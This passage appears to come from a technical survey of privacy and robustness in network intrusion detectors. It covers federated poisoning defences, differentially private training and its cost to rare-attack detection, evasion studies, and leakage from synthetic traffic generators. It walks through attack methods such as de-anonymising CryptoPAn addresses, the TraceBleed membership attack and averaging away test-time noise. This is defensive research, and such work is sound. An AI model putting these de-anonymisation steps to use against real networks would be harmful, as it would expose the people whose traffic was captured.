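This defence relies on the loss that each participant reports. The attacker in the test falsified its loss, which the defence monitors, but an attacker could instead send a poisoned update and report an ordinary loss. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, reject self-reported signals for this reason. Their server compresses each update and measures how much it shrinks and how much detail it loses, since poisoned updates often compress differently. With 9 of 25 participants malicious, the method was the most accurate in 7 of 18 tests and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest. However, it requires the server to read the updates and assumes that participants have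 similar data, and its tests exclude backdoors.

*TinyGuard* (2026) reduces each update to a short list of statistics and looks for outliers. Its precision was about 0.80, so roughly one in five participants it flagged was honest.

Only one of these newer studies uses network traffic. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) trained random forests for three participants on CIC-IDS2017 and had one of them reverse some of its labels. With 60% of labels reversed, the attacker's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33% accuracy, which a server could notice by testing every model on a shared validation set. With 20% reversed, accuracy was still 99.82%, so a more careful attacker would be hard to spot. The joint detector was hardly affected in either case, because the honest participants' trees outvoted the attacker's two to one. For this check, the server needs a copy of each participant's model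 and a set of labelled traffic, which somebody has to provide.

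## Adding noise: the effect on rare attacks and on evasion

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, but the finished detector can still reveal whether a record was in its training data. Engineers can limit that leak by adding random noise during training, and differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. In experiments on network traffic, training with noise made detectors miss many or all of the rarest attacks, even when overall accuracy stayed high. Researchers disagree about whether the noise also makes a model easier to evade, and have tested this mainly on images.

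### The formal guarantee

Take two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, a training procedure M that involves some randomness, and any set E of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

$$P[M(S) \in E] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(S') \in E] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) notes that δ is generally smaller than one divided by the number of records.

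The definition directly limits membership inference. Let E be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member". If the attacker flags a share F of non-members, they can flag at most a share e^ε F + δ of members. The table shows this limit for F = 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Most members the attacker can find | Highest precision if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
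| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 100% | 91.0% |

These limits hold even if the attacker has the model, its training settings and every other record. For comparison, LiRA identified 2.7% of members in the regularised image models that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained without noise. An epsilon of 3 guarantees only slightly more protection, but the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

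### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows.

1. Pick a random batch of B records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a limit C to length C. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each parameter.
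4. Divide by B and update the model as usual.

If g_i is the gradient from record i, the model uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Suppose the clinic upload has the gradient (3, 4), with length 5, and an ordinary web visit has (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. With C = 1, clipping shortens the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. This reduces the unusual record's influence from ten times that of the ordinary one to twice. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether either record was in the batch.

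Every training step reveals a little more about the data, so software called a privacy accountant adds up the loss over the whole run to calculate epsilon. Epsilon depends on the noise multiplier σ, the batch size, the number of steps and δ. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) points out that engineers can change the clipping limit or the learning rate without changing epsilon. For a fixed epsilon, the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of steps, so training for four times as many steps requires doubling σ.

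### Protecting a flow or a person

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately, so for a network detector the privacy guarantee covers one flow record. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) calls this event-level privacy, which hides a single action, and contrasts it with user-level privacy, which hides a user's whole history.

A guarantee for each flow weakens with every flow that a user contributes. For a user with k records, *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) applies a standard result called group privacy:

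$$\varepsilon_{\text{user}} = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_{\text{user}} = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

The next table applies it to a user with 100 flows, starting from a δ of one in a million.

| ε for one flow | ε for the user | δ for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.00017 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 100 | Above 1 |

Since δ is a probability, the bound is meaningless when δ is above 1. A detector with an epsilon of 1 per flow may therefore give this user no formal protection. This is a worst case, and a real attack might achieve much less, but to guarantee her an epsilon of 1 this way, an engineer has to train with an epsilon of 0.01 per flow.

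The usual remedy, which *Click Without Compromise* (2024) describes, is to keep only the first k records from each user. With a cap of 10 flows, an epsilon of 0.1 per flow becomes 1 per user. Caps over longer periods also help. *DPolicy* (2025) considers a release of Wikimedia data that counts at most 10 visits per user per day. Converting the daily guarantee into a monthly one means allowing for 310 visits over 31 days. Adding a cap of 70 visits a month gave an epsilon of 6.72 for the month and hardly affected the usefulness of the data.

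Caps suit intrusion detection less well because a few attacking machines can produce thousands of flows, and a cap would discard most of these examples. Engineers could exempt attack records, but the victims who appear in those records would then lose their protection.

They also need to know which flows belong to whom. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that protecting a user ID is not the same as protecting a person, since some people have several accounts and others share one. Network addresses have the same problem. The employee's laptop and phone may have different addresses, and a whole office may share one public address.

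For an operator who only wants statistics, *DPMon* (2025) describes an easier option, a tool that answers queries about flow records with differential privacy and limits how much one individual can affect each answer. Researchers also use differential privacy to train generators of synthetic traffic. Both approaches still require choosing the unit of privacy protection.

### Why rare attacks suffer most

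DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise whatever the batch contains, but the signal from an attack depends on how many examples of it are in the batch. Suppose each batch has 1,000 records, and C and σ are both 1. If 200 records show the same common attack and their gradients agree, they move the total by up to 200, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An attack that makes up 0.03% of the data appears in about one batch in four and usually moves the total by at most 1, no more than the typical size of the noise.

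Clipping can make this worse. A model that has seen few examples of an attack tends to get them wrong, which produces long gradients, and clipping shortens long gradients the most. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper limit on a private model's loss for each group of records. The part of it due to privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,(\|u\| / \sigma_n)}$$

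where γ is the group's share of the data, Λ is a factor that shrinks as clipping becomes more severe, ‖u‖ is the strength of the group's distinguishing features and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving a group's share of the data doubles this term. The proof covers only a simple two-layer network.

*PrivFly* (Menssouri and Amhoud, 2026) reports the effect in traffic from a small drone. The data contain harmless traffic and three attacks. The rarest attack sends commands through the drone's unprotected control interface and makes up 0.05% of the records. An ordinary neural network recognised all four classes well. When trained with DP-SGD and a noise multiplier of 0.5, the network missed all four test records of the rarest attack.

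| Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 70% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 96% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 11.17 | 97% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 219.11 | 98% | 74% |

An epsilon of 219 offers no meaningful privacy, yet macro-F1 is still about what a detector would score by recognising three of the four classes and missing the other. Part of the loss may therefore come from clipping, or from training settings that suit a non-private model, rather than from noise.

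Menssouri and Amhoud restored detection of the rare attack by creating more examples of it. One of their methods, SMOTE, generates a synthetic record by interpolating between two similar real ones. They first trained a separate network, called an encoder, to fill in hidden features, and they increased the rare class from 10 training records to 500. Macro-F1 rose from 73% to 99% at a noise multiplier of 0.5 and from 70% to 94% at a multiplier of 3. These gains are imprecise because the test set had only four records of the rare attack.

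The synthetic records also weaken the protection of the real ones. If the 490 synthetic records draw evenly on the ten real ones, each real record contributes to about 98 of them. DP-SGD protects each of the 500 records separately, so a real record has much weaker protection than the reported epsilon would normally provide. Menssouri and Amhoud describe adding noise only when they train the final classifier. The encoder learns from real traffic without noise, so the guarantee would not cover it if the operator shared it as part of the detector. These problems matter less if the rare records concern only the attacker, but the encoder also learns from ordinary users' traffic.

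### Noise combined with a median

A federation may want both noise to protect its members' records and a robust rule for combining updates to stop poisoned ones. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* tests the two together. The researchers divided UNSW-NB15 at random among ten simulated clients, so that each had a similar mix of traffic. Every client trained with DP-SGD, and the server took the median of the ten clients' values for each parameter. The researchers measured how evenly the detector performed across attack classes by dividing the detection rate of the worst-detected class by that of the best-detected one.

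| ε | F1 | Worst class divided by best class |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.47 or 0.52, depending on the network |
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.205 |

The ratio at epsilon 1 is based on very little data. The detector caught one of the five worm samples (20%), and catching one more would have roughly doubled the ratio. Shellcode gives firmer evidence of harm because it has 80 samples, of which the detector caught only 52.5%. At epsilon 3, worm detection recovered to between 80% and 100%.

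An earlier run of the same experiment used a fixed learning rate of 0.05 and produced a federated detector that was useless under strong privacy, with an F1 of 0.007 at epsilon 1. When the researchers adjusted the learning rate to the amount of noise, F1 rose to 0.738. A study that adds noise without retuning the model can therefore greatly exaggerate how much privacy protection harms detection.

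The researchers suggest that noise and the median together suppress information about rare attacks, an idea they call geometric indistinguishability. Noise scatters the honest updates, which makes those that carry information about a rare attack harder to distinguish from malicious ones. A rule that discounts outliers may then discount both.

Suppose, for example, that four of ten hospitals have seen worms and send 1.0 for a parameter that helps to recognise them, while the other six send 0. If the server takes the average, it gets 0.4, but if it takes the median, it gets 0 and loses the information even without noise. Now suppose all ten have seen worms, and each sends 0.2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the average and only slightly more, about 0.37, in the median. Either is enough to hide a signal of 0.2. The study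 divided its data evenly, so most classes resemble the second case, and noise may have caused most of the loss there. Real hospitals suffer different attacks, so they would often resemble the first case.

The researchers present their idea as a hypothesis, and their experiment cannot confirm it because they never tested noise without the median. The drone detector stopped detecting its rarest attack without any robust aggregation, so noisy training alone can be enough to cause this failure.

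The results under attack are also hard to interpret. At epsilon 1, when 40% of clients reversed their labels, the ratio for the standard network rose from 0.205 to 0.408. A higher ratio does not necessarily mean a better detector, because a detector that has learned to call harmless traffic malicious may catch more rare attacks just by flagging more traffic overall.

The study also argues that oversampling methods such as SMOTE fail under these conditions, because updates from rare classes remain noisy and the server still discounts them, but it reports no experiment to test this. Menssouri and Amhoud succeeded with SMOTE, but they trained at one site without a median, so their result does not settle the question.

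### Noise on the traffic features

Engineers can also add noise to the features instead of the gradients. *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* proposes HierarchicalDP, which sorts features into security levels and adds a different amount of noise at each level. It cut evasion of traffic classifiers to 23.2% and weakened membership inference, while changing accuracy by at most 4.2%. These are good results for a single defence, but it is less clear what the noise formally protects.

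The paper's abstract gives no epsilon or unit of protection, but it describes a framework that adjusts the features of traffic samples without modifying the model. If the noise is added to records that someone submits to a trained detector, the model has still learned from the original training records, and the noise only makes its answers less exact. A formal guarantee would then cover the submitted record but not the people in the training data. An attacker could also submit the same record 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the effect of the noise by a factor of about ten if the detector draws fresh noise each time.

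The abstract also mentions no test against an adaptive attacker. This matters for the evasion result because random noise can defeat a standard attack without making the model more robust. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) lists randomness at test time as a known cause of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's weaknesses. An adaptive attacker could average the gradients over many noisy copies of a record and follow the average. Until somebody tests this attack, the 23.2% applies only to attackers who ignore the noise.

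Adding noise to the records before training would protect them, but it can severely damage detection. *Differential Privacy for Security Telemetry* (Homayoun, 2026) did this with random forests on UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. It scaled each feature to between 0 and 1, added Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, and set any value outside the range to the nearest limit. At ε = 1, a value of 0.5 has a 61% chance of becoming exactly 0 or 1.

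On UNSW-NB15, the forests detected none of the rarest attacks at any epsilon from 0.1 to 10, with ten runs at each value. On CIC-IDS2017, detection of bots, web attacks and password guessing also fell sharply, in some cases to nearly zero at low epsilon. Accuracy stayed comparatively high because it depends mostly on the common classes.

The privacy was weaker than these epsilons suggest, because each one applies to a single feature. An epsilon of 10 per feature adds up to 400 for a record with 40 features. However, Homayoun kept the model's settings fixed, trained the forests on noisy records and tested them on clean ones. A model tuned for noisy data might detect more of the rare attacks.

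Homayoun's results also show that HierarchicalDP's small change in accuracy could hide errors on rare attacks. In the federated experiment on UNSW-NB15, the four rarest attack classes made up about 2% of the records. A detector could misclassify all of them and lose only about two points of accuracy, well within HierarchicalDP's 4.2% change. Detection rates for each class would show whether this had happened.

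### Does private training make evasion easier?

Tursynbek and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with and without DP-SGD. The private network, with an epsilon below 5, classified 96.5% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary one. The gap grew when the researchers altered the images to fool each network. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one. The private network's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one digit to another, was about 15% closer to the test images.

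It was also less robust to changes not designed to fool it. On brightened images, its accuracy fell to 27.6%, while the ordinary network's remained at 96.7%.

Boenisch and colleagues showed that some private networks in that study probably seemed more robust than ordinary ones only because of gradient masking. They used the boundary attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels, so it works even when the gradients are useless. On one network design, the attack succeeded on 19.1% of images against the ordinary model and on 98.3% against a private model that had resisted a gradient attack.

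The same experiments show how much the clipping limit matters. The private models in the next table all use a noise multiplier of 1.3, and they have the same epsilon because the noise grows with the clipping limit.

| Training | Clipping limit | Success of the boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 19.1% |
| Private | 1 | 21.6% |
| Private | 3 | 26.6% |
| Private | 5 | 51.3% |
| Private | 10 | 86.9% |

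At the lowest limit, private training did little harm. When the attack could make larger changes, that model was even harder to fool than the ordinary one, with a success rate of 70.9% compared with 83.2%. (A later overview, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), cites this study for a rise in membership inference from 19% to 95%, but the figures measure evasion.)

Bu and Zhang's main reply was that earlier researchers had blamed privacy for the effects of badly chosen clipping limits and learning rates. In their main experiment, they took a network that other researchers had already trained on public images and privately trained only its last layer on CIFAR10. They compared settings chosen for the highest accuracy with settings chosen for the highest robust accuracy, and also tried adversarial training.

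| Method | ε | Unaltered images | Pixel changes up to 2/255 | Pixel changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for accuracy | No privacy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% |
| Tuned for accuracy | 2 | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% |
| Tuned for robustness | No privacy | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% |
| Tuned for robustness | 2 | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% |
| Adversarial training | No privacy | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% |
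| Adversarial training | 2 | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% |

At the same epsilon, robust accuracy was either 68.85% or 0.16%, depending on the settings, so private training does not have to make a model easier to fool. But the table also supports the earlier warnings, because an engineer who tunes for accuracy, as most do, ends up with a private model that is easier to fool than the ordinary one. Tuning for robustness instead makes the private model harder to fool than the ordinary one, but lowers the private model's accuracy by about three points.

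Bu and Zhang attribute the benefit to clipping. In ordinary training, the records that are hardest to classify have the largest gradients and move the decision boundary most. Clipping gives every record about equal influence, which in a simple linear model can make the boundary less accurate but more robust.

Their evidence has limits. On CIFAR10 they report only attacks that follow gradients, so they did not repeat the check that exposed the false robustness in 2021. However, multi-step attacks did slightly better than the single-step one, which would be expected if the gradients were intact. The result may also depend on the pretrained network. When Bu and Zhang trained larger models on face photographs, without searching carefully for robust settings, pixel changes of 2/255 reduced one private model to 1.26% accuracy and its non-private counterpart to 1.19%.

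### Later work and what it means for detectors

Later studies have not settled the dispute. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, a 2023 survey, reports that private models are easier to evade, but notes that some settings avoid the problem and recommends more research on when they do. The survey also reports that poisoning can be more effective against private models, while Bu and Zhang cite experiments in which private training made models more resistant to it.

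In 2026, Xu and Chen argued on theoretical grounds that noise can make a model less robust to attack. Noise pushes the model's parameters in random directions, and over many training steps the parameters grow, so a small change to the input has a larger effect on the output. Their upper limit on the loss under attack includes a term proportional to the noise and to the square root of the number of steps. But a higher upper limit does not prove that the actual loss rises. In their experiment on synthetic data, robustness fell only for some groups, and their tests on real images did not include a model trained without privacy for comparison.

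Other researchers combine the two protections. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) adds altered copies of the images to private training to make the model provably robust. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* uses a simpler method, replacing each training record with exactly one altered version. Each record still contributes one clipped gradient, which keeps the privacy accounting manageable. Using several altered versions of each record takes more computation and requires tracking the privacy loss from every version. In Bu and Zhang's table, the combination appears to work, but adversarial training without privacy was still 7.5 points more robust against the larger pixel changes.

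All of these experiments on evasion used images or synthetic data, and the most favourable result would be hard to reproduce with an intrusion detector. Bu and Zhang started from a network trained on public images that resembled their private ones. Xu and Chen weakened this resemblance by rotating the private images. After private training, a pretrained network reached 91% accuracy on unrotated images but only 37% on images rotated by 67.5 degrees. Public traffic datasets come from testbeds and may differ from a hospital's traffic at least as much.

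The loss of accuracy would also do more harm in intrusion detection, where even a small rise in the false positive rate gives analysts many more harmless connections to inspect. The noise protects people from attacks on the model, but these extra inspections could expose more of them to the company's own staff.

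## Synthetic traffic as a substitute for real captures

Noise makes a detector worse at recognising rare attacks, but training on more examples of them can partly make up for this. One organisation seldom has many examples, and others are reluctant to share their captures, which are recordings of the packets on a network. Some researchers therefore train a generative model on real traffic and share its output instead. That output can still contain real addresses and reveal whose traffic the model learned from. There is also little evidence that training on synthetic traffic makes a detector harder to evade.

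### Why defenders want other organisations' traffic

Adversarial training starts from attacks already in the training data, and private checks for poisoned updates rely on a clean root set that should cover every class of traffic. A hospital that has never had a worm infection has no worm records for either purpose. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that generated traffic helps detectors recognise rare attacks, but they do not think it can replace real traffic.

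Companies have several reasons to keep real captures to themselves. In *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data*, Chu, MacMillan and colleagues (2026) explain that packets reveal addresses, while flow records can reveal the layout of a company's network and which other networks it exchanges traffic with. Privacy laws in some countries also restrict exporting personal data. A company could comply by training a generator where the data are stored and exporting only the synthetic traffic.

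### Replacing the addresses

An older approach is to share the real capture with altered addresses. Truncation sets the last bits of each address to zero. According to *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection* (2008), the operators of the Abilene research network zeroed the last 11 bits, which made up to 2,048 addresses indistinguishable. A random permutation gives every address its own pseudonym, but analysts can no longer tell which machines share a subnet.

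Prefix-preserving anonymisation keeps that information. If two addresses have the same first k bits and then differ, so do their pseudonyms. Mohammady, Louafi and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization*, describe how a tool called CryptoPAn does this. If a_i is bit i of the address, bit i of the pseudonym is

$$a'_i = a_i \oplus f_{i-1}(a_1 a_2 \ldots a_{i-1})$$

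The function f uses a secret key to turn the preceding bits into a 0 or a 1, and a 1 flips the current bit. Addresses that begin alike get the same flips until the first bit where they differ.

| Machine | Real address | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | 10.20.4.17 | 143.77.201.182 |
| Attacker's laptop | 10.20.4.99 | 143.77.201.213 |
| Printer in another department | 10.20.9.5 | 143.77.198.40 |

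Suppose the attacker in this invented example once plugged a laptop into the company's network, made a connection from an unusual port, and wrote down the time. CryptoPAn leaves ports and times unchanged, so the attacker can find the connection in the published capture and match 143.77.201.213 to 10.20.4.99. The employee's pseudonym matches the laptop's in the first 25 bits and differs in the 26th, so the same must be true of their real addresses. That leaves 64 possible addresses for the employee out of more than four billion. Mohammady and colleagues warn that an attacker with connections from every subnet might recover all the addresses.

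They remedy this by giving an outside analyst data from which to produce many versions of the capture, only one of which has consistent prefixes. The analyst studies all of them without knowing which is real, and the owner privately retrieves the right result. The method leaked less than 1% of what CryptoPAn leaks, but it requires the analyst to repeat the work for every version and leaves the times and other details of each connection unchanged.

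### Four ways to generate traffic

A generator produces new records instead of altering existing ones. In *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four generators that represent traffic in very different ways.

| Generator | Kind of model | Representation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetShare | Generative adversarial network | Table of values for each flow | Addresses, ports, protocol and selected header fields |
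| NetDiffusion | Diffusion model | Image in which each pixel is one bit | Headers of up to 1,024 packets, without IP addresses |
| TrafficLLM | Transformer | Sequence of hexadecimal digits | Headers of the first packet only |
| NetSSM | State-space model | Sequence of bytes | Headers of every packet in a capture |

NetShare trains two networks against each other, one to generate records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. NetDiffusion gradually turns random noise into an image of packet headers. Software then converts the image into packets and corrects them where they break protocol rules. TrafficLLM and NetSSM predict the next piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. NetSSM carries forward a summary of the earlier bytes, which lets it handle long captures with several connections at once.

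### Coverage and confidence

To measure how many addresses a generator gives away, Tran and colleagues define two quantities. Let T be the set of distinct addresses in the training data and G the set of distinct addresses in the output. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the training data contain five addresses: 10.20.4.17, 10.20.4.22, 10.20.4.31, 10.20.9.5 and 203.0.113.58. The generator outputs 10.20.4.17, 203.0.113.58 and 10.20.7.80. Two of the five real addresses appear, so coverage is 40%. Two of the three generated addresses are real, so confidence is 67%. If another generator outputs all five real addresses and 15 invented ones, coverage is 100% but confidence is 25%, and an attacker would not know which of the 20 were real.

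Neither measure accounts for how sensitive an address is. The clinic's public address reveals something about the people who contacted it, whereas private addresses reveal less because many home networks use the same few.

### What the generators leaked

Tran and colleagues used five datasets: one from smart devices, two from services such as streaming and video calls, and two from attack scenarios. They held back two classes of traffic from each dataset and trained the generators on half of the captures in the remaining classes. To make the attacker's task as hard as possible, they first gave the attacker only the generators' outputs and trained every generator except NetDiffusion for a single epoch (one pass through the data). They could not run every attack on every generator; NetDiffusion, for example, has no IP addresses to leak.

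Membership inference attacks identified between 0% and 88% of training captures at a false positive rate of at most 1%. NetSSM was the most exposed and NetDiffusion the least. If 1% of an attacker's candidates were training captures, about 47% of those flagged by the most successful attack would be training captures.

That figure may overstate how well the attack recognises individual captures. The non-members all came from the two classes that the generators never saw. The attacker's examples of "members" came from the other classes, but the generators had not trained on those captures either. The attack could therefore succeed by recognising classes the generators had seen. Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same class, and they also gave the attacker access to the model's internals. Their attack on NetSSM had a precision of 90% to 98% and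 a false positive rate of 1% to 5%, so NetSSM does seem to leak membership.

In a data extraction attack, the attacker looks for pieces of training data in a model's output. Tran and colleagues counted an output as extractable if it contained ten consecutive tokens from the training data. At least 40% of outputs from NetSSM and TrafficLLM met this test on four of the five datasets, even though the prompts contained only the name of a traffic class. None of NetDiffusion's outputs did. The rates are not directly comparable, since ten tokens are ten bytes for NetSSM but five for TrafficLLM. The copied parts were mostly addresses, which appear at fixed positions and repeat often.

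Even under these conditions, the outputs contained up to about 35% of the source IP addresses in the training data. Confidence exceeded 80% on four datasets. On the dataset examined in detail, addresses that appeared more than 1,000 times were the most likely to leak, and these often belong to important servers.

The study's highest figure, 100% of identifiers, is consistent with its results for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware. The researchers mapped the 100 largest connections in the training data and the 100 largest in NetSSM's output. In the worst case, every device and link matched between the two maps. Networks in these datasets often have few distinct MAC addresses, so 100% may mean a small number of devices. For IP addresses, at most 40% of the machines and 35% of the links matched.

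The researchers also treated a generator as leaking if its output had realistic distributions of fields such as TTL. NetSSM again came closest to the real data overall. That similarity also makes synthetic traffic useful, so this measure cannot distinguish a privacy failure from a good generator.

Access to NetSSM's internals and twice as much training data each raised membership inference success by up to 50 percentage points. More epochs also increased leakage from NetSSM, because it fitted its training data more closely. TrafficLLM's membership leakage stayed about the same or fell slightly. More data can give a model more to memorise, but it can also reduce each record's influence on the model.

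### Recognising a user without an address

The employee's browsing habits may identify her even if no real address appears in the synthetic traffic. *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces* (Jin, Hè and Apostolaki, 2025) tests this with an attack called TraceBleed. A café that has recorded her traffic could use TraceBleed to find out whether her home internet provider trained a generator on her connections. The attack has three steps.

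1. Divide each known user's traffic into overlapping time windows and keep only the packet sizes and the gaps between packets.
2. Train a network to give similar representations to windows from the same user and different ones to windows from other users.
3. Compare the target's windows with the synthetic traffic. If unusually many have a close match, conclude that the generator learned from her.

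TraceBleed worked well on real traffic without using addresses or ports, so CryptoPAn would not stop it. On synthetic traffic, about 58% of the users it labeled as included actually were, compared with 38% for guessing. Jin and colleagues count a generator as leaking whenever the attack's F1 exceeds that of random guessing, and random guessing scores 0.54 on one internet backbone capture. That standard is too easy to meet, because an attacker who answered "included" for all 45 users in that test would score 0.73 without looking at the synthetic traffic.

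Private training often failed to help because it protected individual packets or flows. When Jin and colleagues changed NetShare to protect all traffic from a source address as one unit, it generated only single-packet flows, which are useless for most purposes.

Sharing ten times as much synthetic data raised the TraceBleed attack's F1 by 59% on average. Tran and colleagues found no such effect on extraction or address leakage when they doubled the output. The difference may come from what each attack looks for. A generator can repeat the same memorised addresses however long it runs, while a longer sample gives TraceBleed more windows in which to detect recurring behaviour.

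Jin and colleagues also proposed a defence, TracePatch, which uses evasion to protect users. It alters the synthetic packets until a copy of TraceBleed can no longer recognise any user, while keeping overall statistics close to the original. On NetShare's output, the attack then did worse than guessing, and fidelity fell by 9%. The protection weakens as the owner releases more data. For another generator, TracePatch reduced the attack's F1 by 12%, but by only 0.6% when the output was ten times larger.

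### What protection costs

Tran and colleagues tried five changes to NetSSM's training data. The next table gives the results for captures with one connection each. Accuracy is how often classifiers trained on the synthetic traffic correctly identified devices or services. The researchers did not train intrusion detectors on this traffic.

| Change to the training data | Membership inference, percentage points | Extraction, percentage points | Fidelity score | Classifier accuracy, percentage points |
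|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every address | −38 | −91 | −0.08 | −11 |
| Random pseudonyms | −14 | −91 | −0.05 | −5 |
| Last bits of addresses set to zero | −23 | −91 | 0.00 | −4 |
| Noise on sensitive fields, ε = 0.1 | −3 | 0 | −0.02 | +2 |
| Noise on sensitive fields, ε = 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.01 | −1 |

All three changes to addresses reduced extraction to zero but lowered accuracy somewhat. Adding noise barely lowered accuracy but did little against either attack. It mainly made fields such as TTL less revealing, which the address changes did not do. With several connections per capture, replacing all addresses with one value lowered fidelity by 0.15 and hardly affected membership inference. The study calls its third option prefix-preserving, but that option sets bits to zero, which is truncation, so these results do not apply to CryptoPAn.

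Chu and colleagues added noise during training instead, with epsilon between 0.1 and 4. The attack's precision fell to 51% or less for NetSSM, about the same as guessing, but barely changed for NetShare. They attribute this to NetShare's tendency to produce a few typical records over and over. The training procedure may be another reason, because they started private training from a NetShare model they had already trained without noise. If both stages used the same records, the reported epsilon would not cover what the model learned in the first stage.

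Classifiers trained on the private traffic were usually about as accurate as those trained on the non-private traffic, and sometimes more accurate. However, the tests were unlikely to show much loss of accuracy. Recognising operating systems was so easy that TTL and the source address were nearly enough to do it, while most classifiers did little better than guessing at recognising video-call services, even without noise. NetDiffusion had resisted membership inference, but classifiers trained on its traffic recognised the right operating system only a third of the time, no better than guessing among three.

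*NetDPSyn* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates synthetic traffic from noisy counts instead of training a neural generator. The program counts how often pairs of values occur together, such as a port and an attack label, adds noise to the counts and builds records that match them. At an epsilon of 2, a decision tree trained on these records correctly classified 88.9% of flows in one ten-class dataset, compared with 98.7% after training on real data and 23.5% after training on records from a private version of NetShare. The privacy guarantee covers one packet or flow. The program also merges uncommon values before it builds the records, which could make rare attacks harder to recognize without lowering overall accuracy much.

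### Private generators for rare attacks

Ha, Dang and Dinh (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Generative Augmentation for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Using Differential Privacy*, did measure rare attacks. They trained two private generators on CIC-IDS2017: an adversarial network and a variational autoencoder, which compresses records and learns to rebuild them. They then added the generated attacks to the real training data and trained two kinds of detector.

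With the adversarial generator, both detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, caught all the brute-force attacks and 86% of the infiltration attacks at every epsilon from 0.5 to 8. With the autoencoder, the random forest did equally well. XGBoost caught only 16% of the brute-force attacks and none of the infiltration attacks, even though its overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

The synthetic records may have contributed little to the good results. The random forest caught the same share of infiltrations with every generator and every amount of noise, as one would expect if it was learning mainly from the real attacks. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full comparison with training on real data alone. The 86% detection rate for infiltrations also seems to rest on very few examples, since catching six out of seven would produce it.

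Ha and colleagues tried only one membership attack, which compared candidate records with the synthetic output. It did no better than guessing against the private generators, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51. It also failed against the generators trained without noise, so it gives no evidence that the noise protected anyone. Ha and colleagues say a stronger attack might succeed. Chu and colleagues' attack on NetSSM is more informative because it worked before they added noise and failed afterwards.

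The privacy guarantee covers the generator but not the finished detector, which was trained directly on real records without noise. A hospital could share the synthetic attacks under that guarantee, but sharing the detector might still reveal whose traffic it was trained on.

### Does synthetic traffic make evasion harder?

Most studies test whether synthetic traffic makes a detector more accurate. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained a detector only on synthetic records and reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 on the original CIC-IDS2017 data. That test did not include evasion. As evidence of privacy, they report a statistical distance between real and synthetic data, which cannot rule out that some synthetic records closely copy real ones. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification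 and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (2026) judges synthetic attacks by fidelity, usefulness and privacy, and explicitly excludes evasion.

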